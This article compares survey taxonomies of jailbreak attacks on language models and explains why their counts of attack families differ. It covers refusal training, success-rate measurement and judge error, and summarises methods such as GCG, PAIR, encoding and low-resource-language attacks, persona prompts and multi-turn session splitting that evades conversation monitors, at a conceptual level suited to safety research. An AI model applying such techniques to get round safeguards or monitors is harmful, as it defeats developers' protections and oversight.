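# How many kinds of jailbreak attack exist: why survey taxonomies disagree

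## What a jailbreak is and what a taxonomy counts

A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a language model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. The first widely known examples were prompts that people wrote by hand and shared online, such as "Do Anything Now" (DAN), which told ChatGPT to act as a system without restrictions. Since 2023 researchers have added dozens of methods for producing jailbreaks, many of them automatic, and several surveys sort these methods into families. The surveys disagree, sometimes widely, on how many families there are. To interpret a survey's count, a reader needs to know how it defines a jailbreak and what it groups.

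### Refusal

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a huge body of writing, some of it dangerous, and nothing in this stage stops it from answering harmful requests. Developers then add safety training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) lists the two common methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback trains it to produce answers that human raters prefer. The paper also divides a safety response into a refusal statement and a rationale that explains the refusal.

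*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the refusal statement as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability, which depends little on the prompt beyond a coarse signal that the request is harmful. The paper hypothesizes that learning to refuse resembles fitting an outlier, because the model learns to map a wide range of inputs to one small, nearly constant output. If so, an attacker would only need to keep the coarse signal from appearing, or make some other continuation more likely than the apology, and wouldn't have to make the request seem harmless.

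Researchers at OpenAI also regard refusal training as brittle. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked the company's o3 model the same question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. The model fully answered the neutral, technical version and refused the one that sounded malicious. Their remedy, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to train the model on the safety of its answer rather than of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, so a plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. A model trained this way may give a general, non-operational answer where an older one would have refused. A definition of jailbreaking that mentions only refusal therefore fits newer models less well than it fits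 those of 2023.

### A formal definition

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. ("SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey common in computer security.) The attacker takes a harmful prompt *P* that a safety-trained model *M* would normally refuse and applies a transformation *T* to obtain the jailbreak prompt *P′* = *T*(*P*). The model returns a response *R* = *M*(*P′*). The jailbreak succeeds if a judge decides that *R* fulfils the malicious intent of *P*, written as Judge(*R*, *P*) = true. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another language model.

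The judge receives the original *P* because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Xu and colleagues depart from this in their later definition of the success metric, where the judge receives *P′*. If the request is encoded, the judge then has to decode it before assessing whether the response answers it.

A study can easily break the condition that *M* would normally refuse *P*. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested 17 attack methods with 160 questions that they considered violations of large AI companies' usage policies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that many of these questions were not forbidden under any reasonable reading of the policies, including one about how paid subscriptions work on adult websites. Even without an attack,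 the models in the study answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 questions in a way that counted as success. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, an answer to a question the model never refused is not a jailbreak, though it can still raise an attack's score.

A yes-or-no judge is also a simplification. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) grades responses as full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and merges these into two categories only for its binary analysis. How many borderline responses count as jailbreaks depends on where the four grades are split.

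The symbol *T* also covers two things that Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish. An attack instance is a single transformation of a single prompt, and an attack method is the process that constructs such transformations, often hundreds of them. One method can produce prompts that look very different from each other, so a taxonomy of methods and a taxonomy of prompts may group the same material differently.

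### Access, and the methods that recur

Attack methods differ in how much access to the model they need. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read responses. Xu and colleagues allow black-box attackers to revise their prompts after each refusal and to practise on a substitute model. Of the 34 methods in their overview, only six need full white-box access.

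It is not always clear whether an attack is black-box or white-box. Chu and colleagues class the adaptive attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which they call LAA, as black-box. Xu and colleagues list it as black-box with a substitute model, but call it a white-box method when they discuss the resources it needs.

The following methods recur in most surveys. The access levels are those that Chu and colleagues assign.

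| Attack | How it works | Access |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) | It uses gradients to find a string of characters which, at the end of a request, makes a violating answer more probable. | White-box |
| COLD-Attack | It samples attack text with the help of gradients, treating the text as continuous numbers instead of separate words. | White-box |
| AutoDAN | It evolves existing jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and selects the better candidates. | White-box |
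| GPTFuzzer | It makes random changes to human-written jailbreak prompts and tests the results with the help of language models. | Black-box |
| LAA | It starts from a prompt template and improves an added string by random search. | Black-box |
| PAIR | One language model rewrites the attack prompt again and again, guided by scores from a second model that acts as judge. | Black-box |
| TAP | It works like PAIR but discards candidates that an evaluator model expects to fail. | Black-box |
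| DrAttack | It breaks a request into fragments that look less harmful separately. | Black-box |
| Encoding attacks | They write the request in a code, such as Base64, that the model can read. | Black-box |
| Low-resource-language attacks | They translate the request into a language, such as Zulu, that safety training has covered poorly. | Black-box |
| Persona prompts | They assign the model a character or mode of operation that supposedly has no restrictions. | Black-box |

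### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. Chu and colleagues measured it using GPT-4 as the judge, and counted a response as successful only if it added something to the question, answered it as the attacker wished, and contained some of the requested content. On a sample of 640 responses, GPT-4's judgments matched those of human annotators in 94.84% of cases.

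An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison on the model Llama 2 13B, in which GCG scored 0.31 and Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings by which the model picks its next word, scored 0.89. GCG had one response per request, while Generation Exploitation had 392 and in effect needed only one of them to succeed. If each response succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 0.98 for *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392.

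Repeating a question can be enough to jailbreak a model, even without changing the wording. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 questions from Chu's study, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B fifty times each, at a setting that makes output very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success. LAA, the strongest method in the original study, had a reported success rate of 88%. The judges were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the small gap suggests that the sophistication of the attack adds rather little.

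The judge's errors enter the rate too. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected success rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, exactly half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are nonetheless 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors raise the rate for one system and lower it for the other. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between attack methods. Strings of nonsense characters may draw confused responses that a judge mistakes for successes, which would inflate the measured success rates of GCG-type methods.

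Some requests succeed without an attack, and one way to account for this is to test each model twice. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests with and without an attack to eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). MLCommons is a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that Maple and colleagues call the resilience gap. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues leave the cause open; the models may have failed to understand the altered requests, or may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused.

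### Hazards and attacks

A benchmark of this sort contains two taxonomies that are easy to confuse, one of hazards and one of attacks. The MLCommons scheme takes this distinction from an earlier paper by Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy, and is identified by the content of the output. An attack is the strategy that induces the model to produce that output, such as encoding or a persona. The paper defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity.

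The subject of a harmful request doesn't determine the attack method. An attacker can use the same code to disguise a request about weapons or one about private data, or use a persona prompt for either. The v1.0 benchmark therefore takes 24 requests from each of eleven hazard categories and applies attacks from a separate taxonomy to them. Chu and colleagues similarly sort their questions into 16 categories of violation and their 17 attack methods into six families, and only the number of families bears on how many kinds of jailbreak there are.

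*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which presents its own taxonomy, criticises some earlier ones for emphasising categories of risk over jailbreaking techniques. If a tester files every successful attack under a heading such as "policy evasion", encoding attacks are grouped with attacks that make small changes to wording, and the tester cannot tell which defence failed.

### Three choices behind every count

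Even among taxonomies that cover only attacks, the number of groups depends on decisions that the attacks themselves don't settle. The same is true of sorting books. Sorting them by binding gives two groups, hardbacks and paperbacks, while sorting them by subject may give a dozen. A paperback cookbook and a paperback novel share a group under the first scheme but not the second, and neither scheme is wrong. The total also depends on whether pamphlets count as books and whether history is treated as one subject or divided by century.

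Jailbreak taxonomies differ in which attacks they include. The MLCommons taxonomy covers only single prompts from a user. It leaves out attacks that unfold over a conversation, tampering with training, and instructions that reach a model through documents or tools. Xu and colleagues include attacks that unfold over a conversation and give them their own family, but exclude attacks that fine-tune the target model or write the start of its answer. Chu and colleagues include Generation Exploitation, which does not fit the formula *P′* = *T*(*P*) because it leaves the prompt unchanged. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a scheme for the neighbouring field of prompt injection (slipping instructions into a model's input to divert it from its task), excludes automated prompt search, which MLCommons includes.

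Such decisions can change the number of families. One of the six families in Chu's scheme contains only Generation Exploitation, and one of the seven in Xu and colleagues' scheme contains only GPTFuzzer. Without that one method, either scheme would have one fewer family.

After deciding which attacks to include, authors choose a property to sort them by. Suppose PAIR produces a prompt that gives the model a persona. The prompt belongs with the output of other automatic methods if attacks are sorted by how they were made, but with handwritten persona prompts if they are sorted by content. Many authors say they sort by "mechanism", but they use the word loosely. MLCommons uses it to mean the way a prompt manipulates the model, which is a description of the prompt and not a finding about processes inside the model. The MLCommons paper also requires a single criterion each time a group is divided.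 Without that rule, one level may split by intent and the next by format, and a new attack has no obvious place.

The last choice is the level at which to count. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families at the top, eight categories below them and seventeen entries at the bottom, so four, eight and seventeen are all correct counts. *Guarding the Guardrails* also has three levels, with seven families at the top, so the comparable MLCommons count is four.

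## How many families the surveys report

Published counts of the kinds of jailbreak range from two to several dozen, partly because the taxonomies classify different things. Some classify the weaknesses that attacks exploit, some classify prompts that people wrote, and others classify methods that researchers published.

### What the schemes sort

The smallest count is two, from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). In *Jailbroken* they trace attacks to two ways safety training fails: it can conflict with the model's other training goals, and it can fail to cover inputs the model still understands. They wanted to explain jailbreaks rather than list them, and each failure mode covers many. Their examples of the second include ciphers, Morse code, Pig Latin, synonyms, words split into pieces, translation and requests for unusual output formats, and another author might count each of these separately.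 *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the same two failure modes and refines them by the domains of language that a model's training covers.

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) asked how many types of prompt can jailbreak a model. They took 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected them. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an online guide. They then merged some patterns, added others and sorted again until they agreed on ten, which they grouped into three types by the intention behind the prompt. Pretending moves the question into another setting, such as a game. Attention shifting changes both the setting and the task, for instance from answering a question to continuing a text. Privilege escalation is an attempt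 to switch the restrictions off altogether.

Of the three types, pretending occurs in 76 of the 78 prompts (97.44%), privilege escalation in 14 (17.96%) and attention shifting in 5 (6.41%). The counts add up to more than 78 because one prompt can belong to several types. Counting three types makes the collection seem more varied than it was, since nearly every prompt relied on pretending.

Later collections were much larger. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) covers 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord. Three researchers coded the prompts by category and by pattern. One of the categories, "hybrid strategies", is for prompts that combine several of the other categories, so it adds one to the count without adding a technique.

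The organisers of HackAPrompt, a global competition that Schulhoff and colleagues described in 2023, analysed over 600,000 prompts and listed 29 techniques, according to Zhou, Sun and Meng in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*. That is nearly 8,000 times as many prompts as Liu and colleagues had, but only about three times as many entries. *SoK: PIAtlas* notes that the 29 techniques overlap and came from the literature as well as the competition. They also cover "prompt hacking" in general, which includes prompt injection, so the two lists aren't strictly comparable. Still, the size of a collection seems to have little to do with how many groups researchers find in it.

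A long list of techniques can also cover a narrow range of attacks. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng et al., 2024) lists 40 techniques, all of which persuade a model as one might persuade a person. The attack that Zeng's group based on this work takes up two of the 43 entries in the overview by Zhou and colleagues.

Inie and colleagues (2023) studied people who attack language models, and their scheme has three nested levels: categories, strategies and techniques. 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, adopted the scheme for its *Jailbreak Taxonomy*. *Jailbreak Taxonomy* defines a strategy as a high-level plan and a technique as a specific means of carrying it out, such as a change of wording or format. Each attack is classified at all three levels, so the number of kinds depends on which level one counts.

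Most of the recent schemes sort published methods. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides them first by the attacker's access and then into six categories. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review since extended to 2026, also has six categories. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 272 studies, including work on defences, benchmarks and datasets. Its experiments used 20 attacks.

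Two other 2026 works deliberately limit which attacks they cover. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is a benchmark for the filters and detectors that guard a language model, and its taxonomy covers attacks suited to testing such detectors. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) sorts only multi-turn attacks, which spread over several messages.

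| Scheme | Year | Material sorted | Groups, from the top level down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 2023 | Weaknesses of safety training | 2 failure modes |
| Liu and colleagues | 2023 | 78 prompts from one website | 3 types, 10 patterns |
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | Over 600,000 competition prompts, and earlier literature | 29 techniques |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2024 | Ways of persuading a model | 40 techniques |
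| Yi and colleagues | 2024 | Published methods | 2 classes, 6 categories |
| Chu and colleagues, first version | 2024 | 13 methods | 4 families |
| Chu and colleagues, revised | 2025 | 17 methods | 6 families |
| Peng and colleagues | 2024, later revised | Literature, mainly from 2022 to 2026 | 6 families |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | 2025 | Jailbreak techniques | 7 families, with two levels below |
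| Xu and colleagues | 2026 | 34 methods | 7 families |
| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 272 studies | 2 classes, 7 groups, 22 techniques |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2026 | 43 methods from 36 papers | 2 phases, 4 weaknesses, 9 ways to exploit them |
| Waibl and colleagues | 2026 | Attacks for testing detectors | 3 categories, 13 techniques |
| Li and colleagues | 2026 | Multi-turn attacks | 4 dimensions |
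| MLCommons | 2026 | Single prompts from a user | 4 families, 8 categories, 17 entries |
| *SoK: PIAtlas* | 2026 | Prompt injections | 6 classes, 34 techniques, 131 sub-techniques |

Every scheme in the table has two to seven top-level groups, except HackAPrompt's and Zeng's, which are lists of techniques. The hierarchical schemes range from 6 groups to 131 at the lowest level for which the table gives a figure. Much of the apparent disagreement arises when one author quotes the top of a hierarchy and another quotes the bottom. Some of the disagreement is real, though, and it hasn't shrunk over time. The 2026 schemes alone have two, three, four, six and seven groups at the top level.

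### How the level changes the count

Like the MLCommons hierarchy, Hong and colleagues' scheme allows several correct counts, giving two, seven or 22 kinds of attack. A reader who sees two and 22 cited separately may not realise that both figures come from the same page.

Using one word for two levels of classification adds to the confusion. Liu and colleagues report ten patterns and three categories in their abstract, but in their list of contributions they describe a model with ten categories. Later writers can therefore cite the same study for either three categories or ten.

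The top level of a taxonomy isn't always the most useful one to quote. Yi and colleagues first separate white-box from black-box attacks, as do Hong and colleagues, but this split describes what the attacker can see, not what the attack does. The second level is more informative, and the two schemes differ there. Yi and colleagues have three categories on each side, while Hong and colleagues have five black-box groups and two white-box ones.

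Surveys that first divide attacks into white-box and black-box don't fully agree on where the boundary lies. Some attacks change how the model picks its next word without needing its weights. Yi and colleagues class these as white-box, while Hong and colleagues list them as black-box, although they describe the access required as something in between.

Even the lowest level doesn't have a fixed degree of detail. Waibl and colleagues count encoding as one technique and treat Base64, ROT13 and leetspeak (which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols) as versions of it. Listing the three separately would raise their total from 13 techniques to 15. The difference can be much larger. As *SoK: PIAtlas* points out, a 2026 survey of prompt injection by Wang and colleagues puts most hand-written attacks under one heading, "manual template", where HackAPrompt has many separate entries.

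A list of techniques can also give the wrong idea of what a study tested, as in *BELLS-O*. Waibl and colleagues planned to rewrite each of 720 plain requests with all 13 techniques. Five of these are forms of psychological manipulation, such as role-play and appeals to authority, and required a language model to invent a scenario for each rewrite. To save money, the researchers had these five techniques share one rewrite per request. This reduced the planned total to 720 × 9 = 6,480 prompts, of which 6,406 remained after 74 translations failed a quality check. As a result, low-resource languages have almost as many prompts as all five psychological techniques together. For judging how broadly the benchmark tests a detector, nine kinds of attack is a better count than 13.

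A single paper may also contain several taxonomies. Zhou and colleagues sort the same 43 methods both by four types of weakness and along four practical dimensions: how often the attacker interacts with the model, whether the prompt reads as natural language, which models the attack needs access to, and what part language models play in carrying it out. "Four" could refer to either scheme. Hong and colleagues have separate taxonomies for attacks, defences and model weaknesses. One of the seven groups in their attack taxonomy consists of attacks that exploit model weaknesses, but the weaknesses themselves are listed in a separate taxonomy with its own count.

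### How the scope changes the count

Chu and colleagues sorted 13 methods into four families in the first version of their study. The revised version, published as *JailbreakRadar* (2025), sorts 17 methods into six. The new total partly reflects how finely they divide automatic attacks. Three of the six families contain prompts generated by software: one for heuristic search, one for methods that respond to feedback such as gradients or scores, and one for methods that train a language model to write the prompts. Combining these three would reduce the total to four families.

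A count of families can rise because a survey lists more attacks or because it divides them more finely, and the total alone isn't enough to tell which. In this case the number of methods grew by about a third and the number of families by half, so the average family shrank from just over three methods to just under three.

A narrower scope can lower the count even when the classification stays the same. If Hong and colleagues had adopted the scope of MLCommons, which covers only single prompts from a user, they would have had to drop two of their seven groups. One is multi-turn attacks, which contains two techniques. The other contains four techniques that alter the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it on harmful material or planting a hidden trigger. That would leave at most five groups and at most 16 of their 22 techniques.

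Surveys of methods also need a rule for variants, which is hard to apply strictly. Zhou and colleagues considered papers from 2023 to 2025 and kept those with a clear attack procedure, a full description of the models involved and quantitative experiments. They excluded, among other things, "minor variations without novel contributions", which left 43 methods from 36 papers.

The difference between 43 and 36 comes from seven papers that supply two entries each. AutoDAN appears once in its normal form and once for use against models other than the one it was developed on. AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write suffixes, appears once with a single attempt per request and once with ten. Zhou and colleagues class it as learning-based with one attempt and as both learning-based and search-based with ten, so its category depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. GCG and Faster-GCG,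 which come from different papers, also have separate entries. Another author could apply the same exclusion rule to the same literature and reach a noticeably lower figure.

Waibl and colleagues left attacks out for a different reason. Methods such as GCG and PAIR search for a prompt that works against a particular model, so the result depends on that model. A detector, however, should flag a jailbreak attempt whether or not it would have succeeded against a particular target. Waibl and colleagues therefore didn't run any of these searches and included only typical examples of what they produce. Their scheme lists adversarial suffixes as one of six forms of obfuscation, alongside ASCII art and rare languages. It has no separate family for automatic attacks, which fill three of the six families in the revised scheme of Chu and colleagues.

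This choice is sensible for a benchmark of detectors, which would otherwise partly measure how closely the guarded model resembles the one the attacker practised on. But the three categories can't serve as an estimate of how many kinds of jailbreak exist, because they were never meant to cover all of them.

Taxonomies differ widely in how they treat multi-turn attacks. MLCommons leaves them out. Xu and colleagues make them one of seven families. Hong and colleagues also put them in one group, which they divide into attacks that spread a harmful purpose across harmless-looking messages and attacks that become steadily more explicit. Peng and colleagues place them one level lower, as a subdivision of attacks written by people.

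Li and colleagues, who study nothing else, distinguish four ways of organising a harmful intention over a conversation:

- Dialogue escalation leads the conversation towards the harmful request step by step.
- Strategy refinement keeps the request the same and revises the approach in the light of earlier replies.
- Trajectory branching follows several lines of conversation and uses what happens in one to guide the others.
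- Session splitting divides the request among separate conversations and combines the answers afterwards.

The four groups can overlap, and Li and colleagues give a method every label that describes an essential part of how it works. They defend the finer division on the grounds that a monitor would have to observe different things to detect different groups. A system that reads whole conversations can detect gradual escalation, but it can't detect a request whose parts arrive in separate conversations unless it links those conversations. This is a good reason for monitor designers to keep the groups separate. The division has less experimental support, because Li and colleagues ran controlled tests only on methods in the first two groups and analysed branching and splitting without such tests.

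A much wider comparison suggests that taxonomies usually differ in scope. For *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes for jailbreaks and prompt injection, an average of about 34 per scheme. Of these, 779 concern, at least in part, how the text of an attack is constructed. The other 709 concern something else, such as the attacker's goal, the channel through which the text reaches the model, or how the attacker searched for the text. A taxonomy that covered only the construction of the text would therefore leave out nearly half of these categories.

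Damianakis and Psounis fitted all 779 into the six classes of their own scheme, and they treat this as evidence that six classes are enough for the attacks known so far. This evidence is rather weak, because they did the matching themselves and a broad class can include almost anything. They don't claim to have proved the point, and they say what kind of attack would require a seventh class.

### Equal counts with different contents

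Two surveys that report the same number of families may cover entirely different attacks. The two schemes with four groups for 2026 are those of MLCommons and of Li and colleagues, and by their stated scopes, no attack belongs in both. MLCommons considers only attacks that use a single prompt, while Li and colleagues consider only attacks that use several.

A more surprising case is that of Peng and colleagues, because they name Chu and colleagues as their model. Peng and colleagues credit *JailbreakRadar* with sorting attacks by how they are generated, and not by surface features such as the medium, and they present their own taxonomy as following that framework. It has six families, like the original. But the six families of Chu and colleagues are human-based, obfuscation-based, heuristic-based, feedback-based, fine-tuning-based and parameter-based, whereas those of Peng and colleagues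 are the following:

- human-crafted attacks, which rely on the meaning of a prompt that someone wrote
- optimization-based attacks, in which software searches for a prompt that works
- attacks that exploit the model itself
- cross-modal attacks, which use images, together with attacks that use other languages
- attacks that an autonomous AI system conducts
- reasoning-exploiting attacks, which interfere with the steps a model writes out before it answers

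Only the first family has an obvious counterpart, and even its contents differ between the surveys. Chu and colleagues limit their human-based family to complete prompts from the internet and put attacks that disguise a request in their obfuscation-based family. Peng and colleagues have no obfuscation family. Their human-crafted family includes word-substitution ciphers, pictures made of typed characters, multi-turn attacks, and attacks that give the model harmful examples to imitate.

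Peng and colleagues, however, merge automatic methods that Chu and colleagues separate. Chu's scheme puts AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer in the heuristic-based family and GCG and PAIR in the feedback-based one, while Peng's puts all four in the optimization-based family. The extra families in Peng's scheme cover images, autonomous attackers and attacks on a model's reasoning, none of which has a family in Chu's.

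Some of these changes make sense, because Peng and colleagues reviewed literature up to 2026 and wanted to include attacks that had become prominent since Chu and colleagues made their selection. But the new families are not all defined by the same criterion as the old ones. "Human-crafted" describes who made the prompt, "cross-modal" describes the medium, and "reasoning-exploiting" describes the part of the model's behaviour that the attack interferes with. If an autonomous agent sent an image that disrupted a model's reasoning, the attack would fit three of the six families. Both schemes have six families, apparently by coincidence.

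The schemes with seven families also differ in whether a method can belong to more than one. Xu and colleagues place each method in one family, based on the mechanism they consider dominant. Hong and colleagues give a method every label that applies because, they explain, a single dominant label would hide combinations. *Guarding the Guardrails* also lets its families overlap. The sizes of exclusive families add up to the number of methods, but the sizes of overlapping families can add up to much more, and a large family may consist mainly of attacks that also belong to others.

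Surveys can even use the same name for different kinds of attack. Yi and colleagues also have six categories, and they and Chu and colleagues each call one "fine-tuning-based". Yi and colleagues mean that the attacker retrains the target model on harmful examples until it no longer refuses, whereas Chu and colleagues mean that the attacker leaves the target unchanged and trains a second model to write jailbreak prompts. The first kind requires the ability to alter the target, while the second can work against a model that the attacker reaches only through its ordinary interface.

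## What makes two attacks the same kind

To decide whether two attacks are the same kind, most published schemes rely mainly on one of four bases of classification:

- By production, two attacks are the same kind if similar processes generated their prompts, such as writing by hand or a search guided by gradients.
- By presentation, they are the same kind if their prompts put the request to the model in the same way, for example inside a story or in a code.
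- By weakness, they are the same kind if they succeed because of the same flaw in the model or its training.
- By goal, they are the same kind if the attacker wants the same sort of harmful output.

A researcher can apply the first criterion after reading how a method works, and the second after reading its prompts. Applying the third requires knowing why the attack succeeds, which is much harder to establish.

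### Production

Chu and colleagues first sort the methods by whether they alter the forbidden question. Only Generation Exploitation leaves it unchanged, so it has a family to itself. They divide the other 16 methods into five families by how the altered prompt is produced.

The boundary between two of these families, heuristic-based and feedback-based methods, is thin. Heuristic-based methods change prompts by mutation, random search or a genetic algorithm, and start from an existing jailbreak prompt to keep the search manageable. Feedback-based methods use gradients or scores to make targeted changes, and depend less on such a starting point. But a random search also needs feedback to select which changes to keep. LAA, as Yi and colleagues describe it, keeps a random change to its added string if the change makes a chosen first word of the answer more probable. GCG is partly random too,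 since it uses gradients to shortlist replacements, then tries a random selection of them and keeps the best. The two methods are placed in different families because GCG uses feedback to choose which changes to try, whereas LAA uses it only to judge changes it has already tried.

The obfuscation-based family fits the criterion least well. Its attacks encode a request in Base64, translate it into Zulu or break it into fragments. They all disguise the request's text, but either a program or a person with a dictionary could do the disguising.

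Yi and colleagues first divide attacks by the attacker's access to the target. This also groups attacks by how they are produced, since access limits which processes an attacker can use. The second division is by the information or tool the attacker uses. In white-box attacks, the attacker uses gradients or logits (the raw scores from which a model computes the probability of each possible next word), or retrains the target. In black-box attacks, the attacker fits the request into a template, rewrites it in another language or code, or has a language model write the prompt.

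Some of their placements depend more on resemblance to GCG than on the stated criterion. They discuss LAA's random search under gradient-based attacks, although it uses no gradients. They also include there a method that attacks a black-box target by running GCG on a substitute model. They place COLD-Attack under logits, while Chu and colleagues group it with GCG. Both placements are defensible because COLD-Attack uses gradients to search among logits.

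In their *SoK*, Xu and colleagues say that a distinct underlying mechanism defines each of their seven types:

| Type | What defines it |
|---|---|
| Logprob | Use of signals such as word probabilities, classifier scores or gradients |
| LLM | Another language model writes or refines the prompt |
| Template | Controlled changes to a set of complete prompts |
| Strategy | Manipulative devices that people designed, such as personas |
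| Shuffle | Small edits to the text, such as reordering or extra spaces |
| Multi-round | Gradual steering over several turns of conversation |
| Flaw | A weakness of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages |

The first three types describe how an attack is produced, and the fourth partly does too, because it requires a human designer. "Shuffle" describes a change to the text, "multi-round" describes the form of the exchange, and "flaw" describes a weakness of the model. An attack in which a language model planned a gradual conversation around a persona would therefore fit three definitions at once. Xu and colleagues classify such attacks by their dominant mechanism, but this rule gives no way to weigh the tool that wrote a prompt against the form of the conversation.

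Researchers can disagree even about how many rounds of conversation an attack takes. Xu and colleagues list DeepInception, which asks for stories nested inside one another, as a multi-round attack, while Zhou and colleagues list it as a one-shot attack, which needs a single query.

### Presentation

The three types that Liu and colleagues found in human-written prompts (pretending, attention shifting and privilege escalation) describe how a prompt presents its request. The categories in *Don't Listen To Me*, which include disguised intent, role-play and structured response, do the same, as do the 40 persuasion techniques that Zeng's group collected. Someone who has only the prompt can apply these categories, so they suit moderators and researchers working with prompts from the internet, who usually don't know how a prompt was produced.

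The categories also stay the same when an attacker automates the work. Zeng's group rewrote harmful requests using each of their persuasion techniques, then fine-tuned a language model on the results so that it could apply the techniques to new requests. Generating prompts with a model is a different method from writing them by hand, but the prompts still rely on persuasion.

Sorting attacks by presentation works poorly when the text has no readable content. The strings that GCG adds to a request contain no pretense, persuasion or explanation. To handle this, Zhou and colleagues separately distinguish natural prompts from perturbed ones, which look like nonsense. But they also count CipherChat, which writes requests in a cipher, as perturbed. A reader who knows the cipher can recover the request, whereas GCG's strings contain no hidden message.

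Production and presentation are also related. In Zhou and colleagues' table, five methods use full access to the target to influence how its answer begins. Four produce perturbed text, and the fifth, AutoDAN, evolves prompts that people wrote. The correlation between this kind of production and perturbed text is 0.57, where 0 would mean no association and 1 would mean the two always occur together. Zhou and colleagues regard the nonsense as a by-product of the search, since the search rewards only the effect on the model and not readability. In such cases, a category for unreadable prompts adds little to what the production method already implies.

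### Weakness

Wei and colleagues introduced this basis with their two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González and colleagues restate the two in terms of training data. They imagine scoring every response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and again for harmfulness. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful responses overlap, because one part of the training favours an answer and another favours a refusal. Mismatched generalization arises where the model learned from general training but later safety training had no examples.

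Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness. Safety training covered the harmful material but with too few examples, so a small change to the input can stop the model from refusing. Their fourth class, mixed attacks, contains methods that exploit at least two of the three weaknesses.

They also divide mismatched generalization by whether the attacker manipulates the input or the output. Translating a request into a rare language changes the input. Supplying the first words of the model's answer, or changing the settings by which it picks words, acts on the output. The division matters for defence because a filter that screens prompts may catch a translated request but can't detect a change to those settings. A developer has to prevent that change by not letting users control the settings.

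Zhou and colleagues distinguish four weaknesses. They attribute two to training and two to the way a model processes text and generates an answer, and they define each with a formula. In simplified form, the attacker chooses a transformation *T* of the request *x* that makes the product

*L*(*T*(*x*)) × *F*(*T*(*x*))

as large as possible. *L* measures how strongly the model tends towards the harmful answer, and it appears in all four formulas. The classes differ only in the second factor, *F*.

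| Weakness | What *F* measures | Proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | How rare such a prompt is in the training data | Safety training in more languages and fields; detection of unusual inputs |
| Implicit pattern | How closely the prompt resembles human behaviour that the model learned, such as deference to authority | Safety training on role-play and appeals to authority |
| Attention dilution | How far harmless text outweighs harmful text, both in length and in the model's attention | Dividing the input into segments; monitoring attention |
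| Prefix dependency | How strongly the opening of an answer favours compliance, reduced by the model's ability to correct itself | Checks during and after generation |

"Attention" here is a technical term for the weights by which a model decides how much each part of the input influences its processing. The weights add up to 1, so anything that harmless text gains, harmful text loses. In the formula, the factor for attention dilution is

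*F* = (length of *T*(*x*) ÷ length of *x*) × (attention to distracting text ÷ attention to harmful text).

A long prompt raises the first ratio, and an absorbing side task raises the second.

Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Against The Achilles’ Heel*, sort attacks by the capabilities of models. Their survey covers 129 papers and has four areas:

- Completion compliance uses a model's tendency to continue a text.
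- Instruction indirection uses its ability to follow instructions.
- Generalization glide uses its ability to transfer skills, for instance from one language to another.
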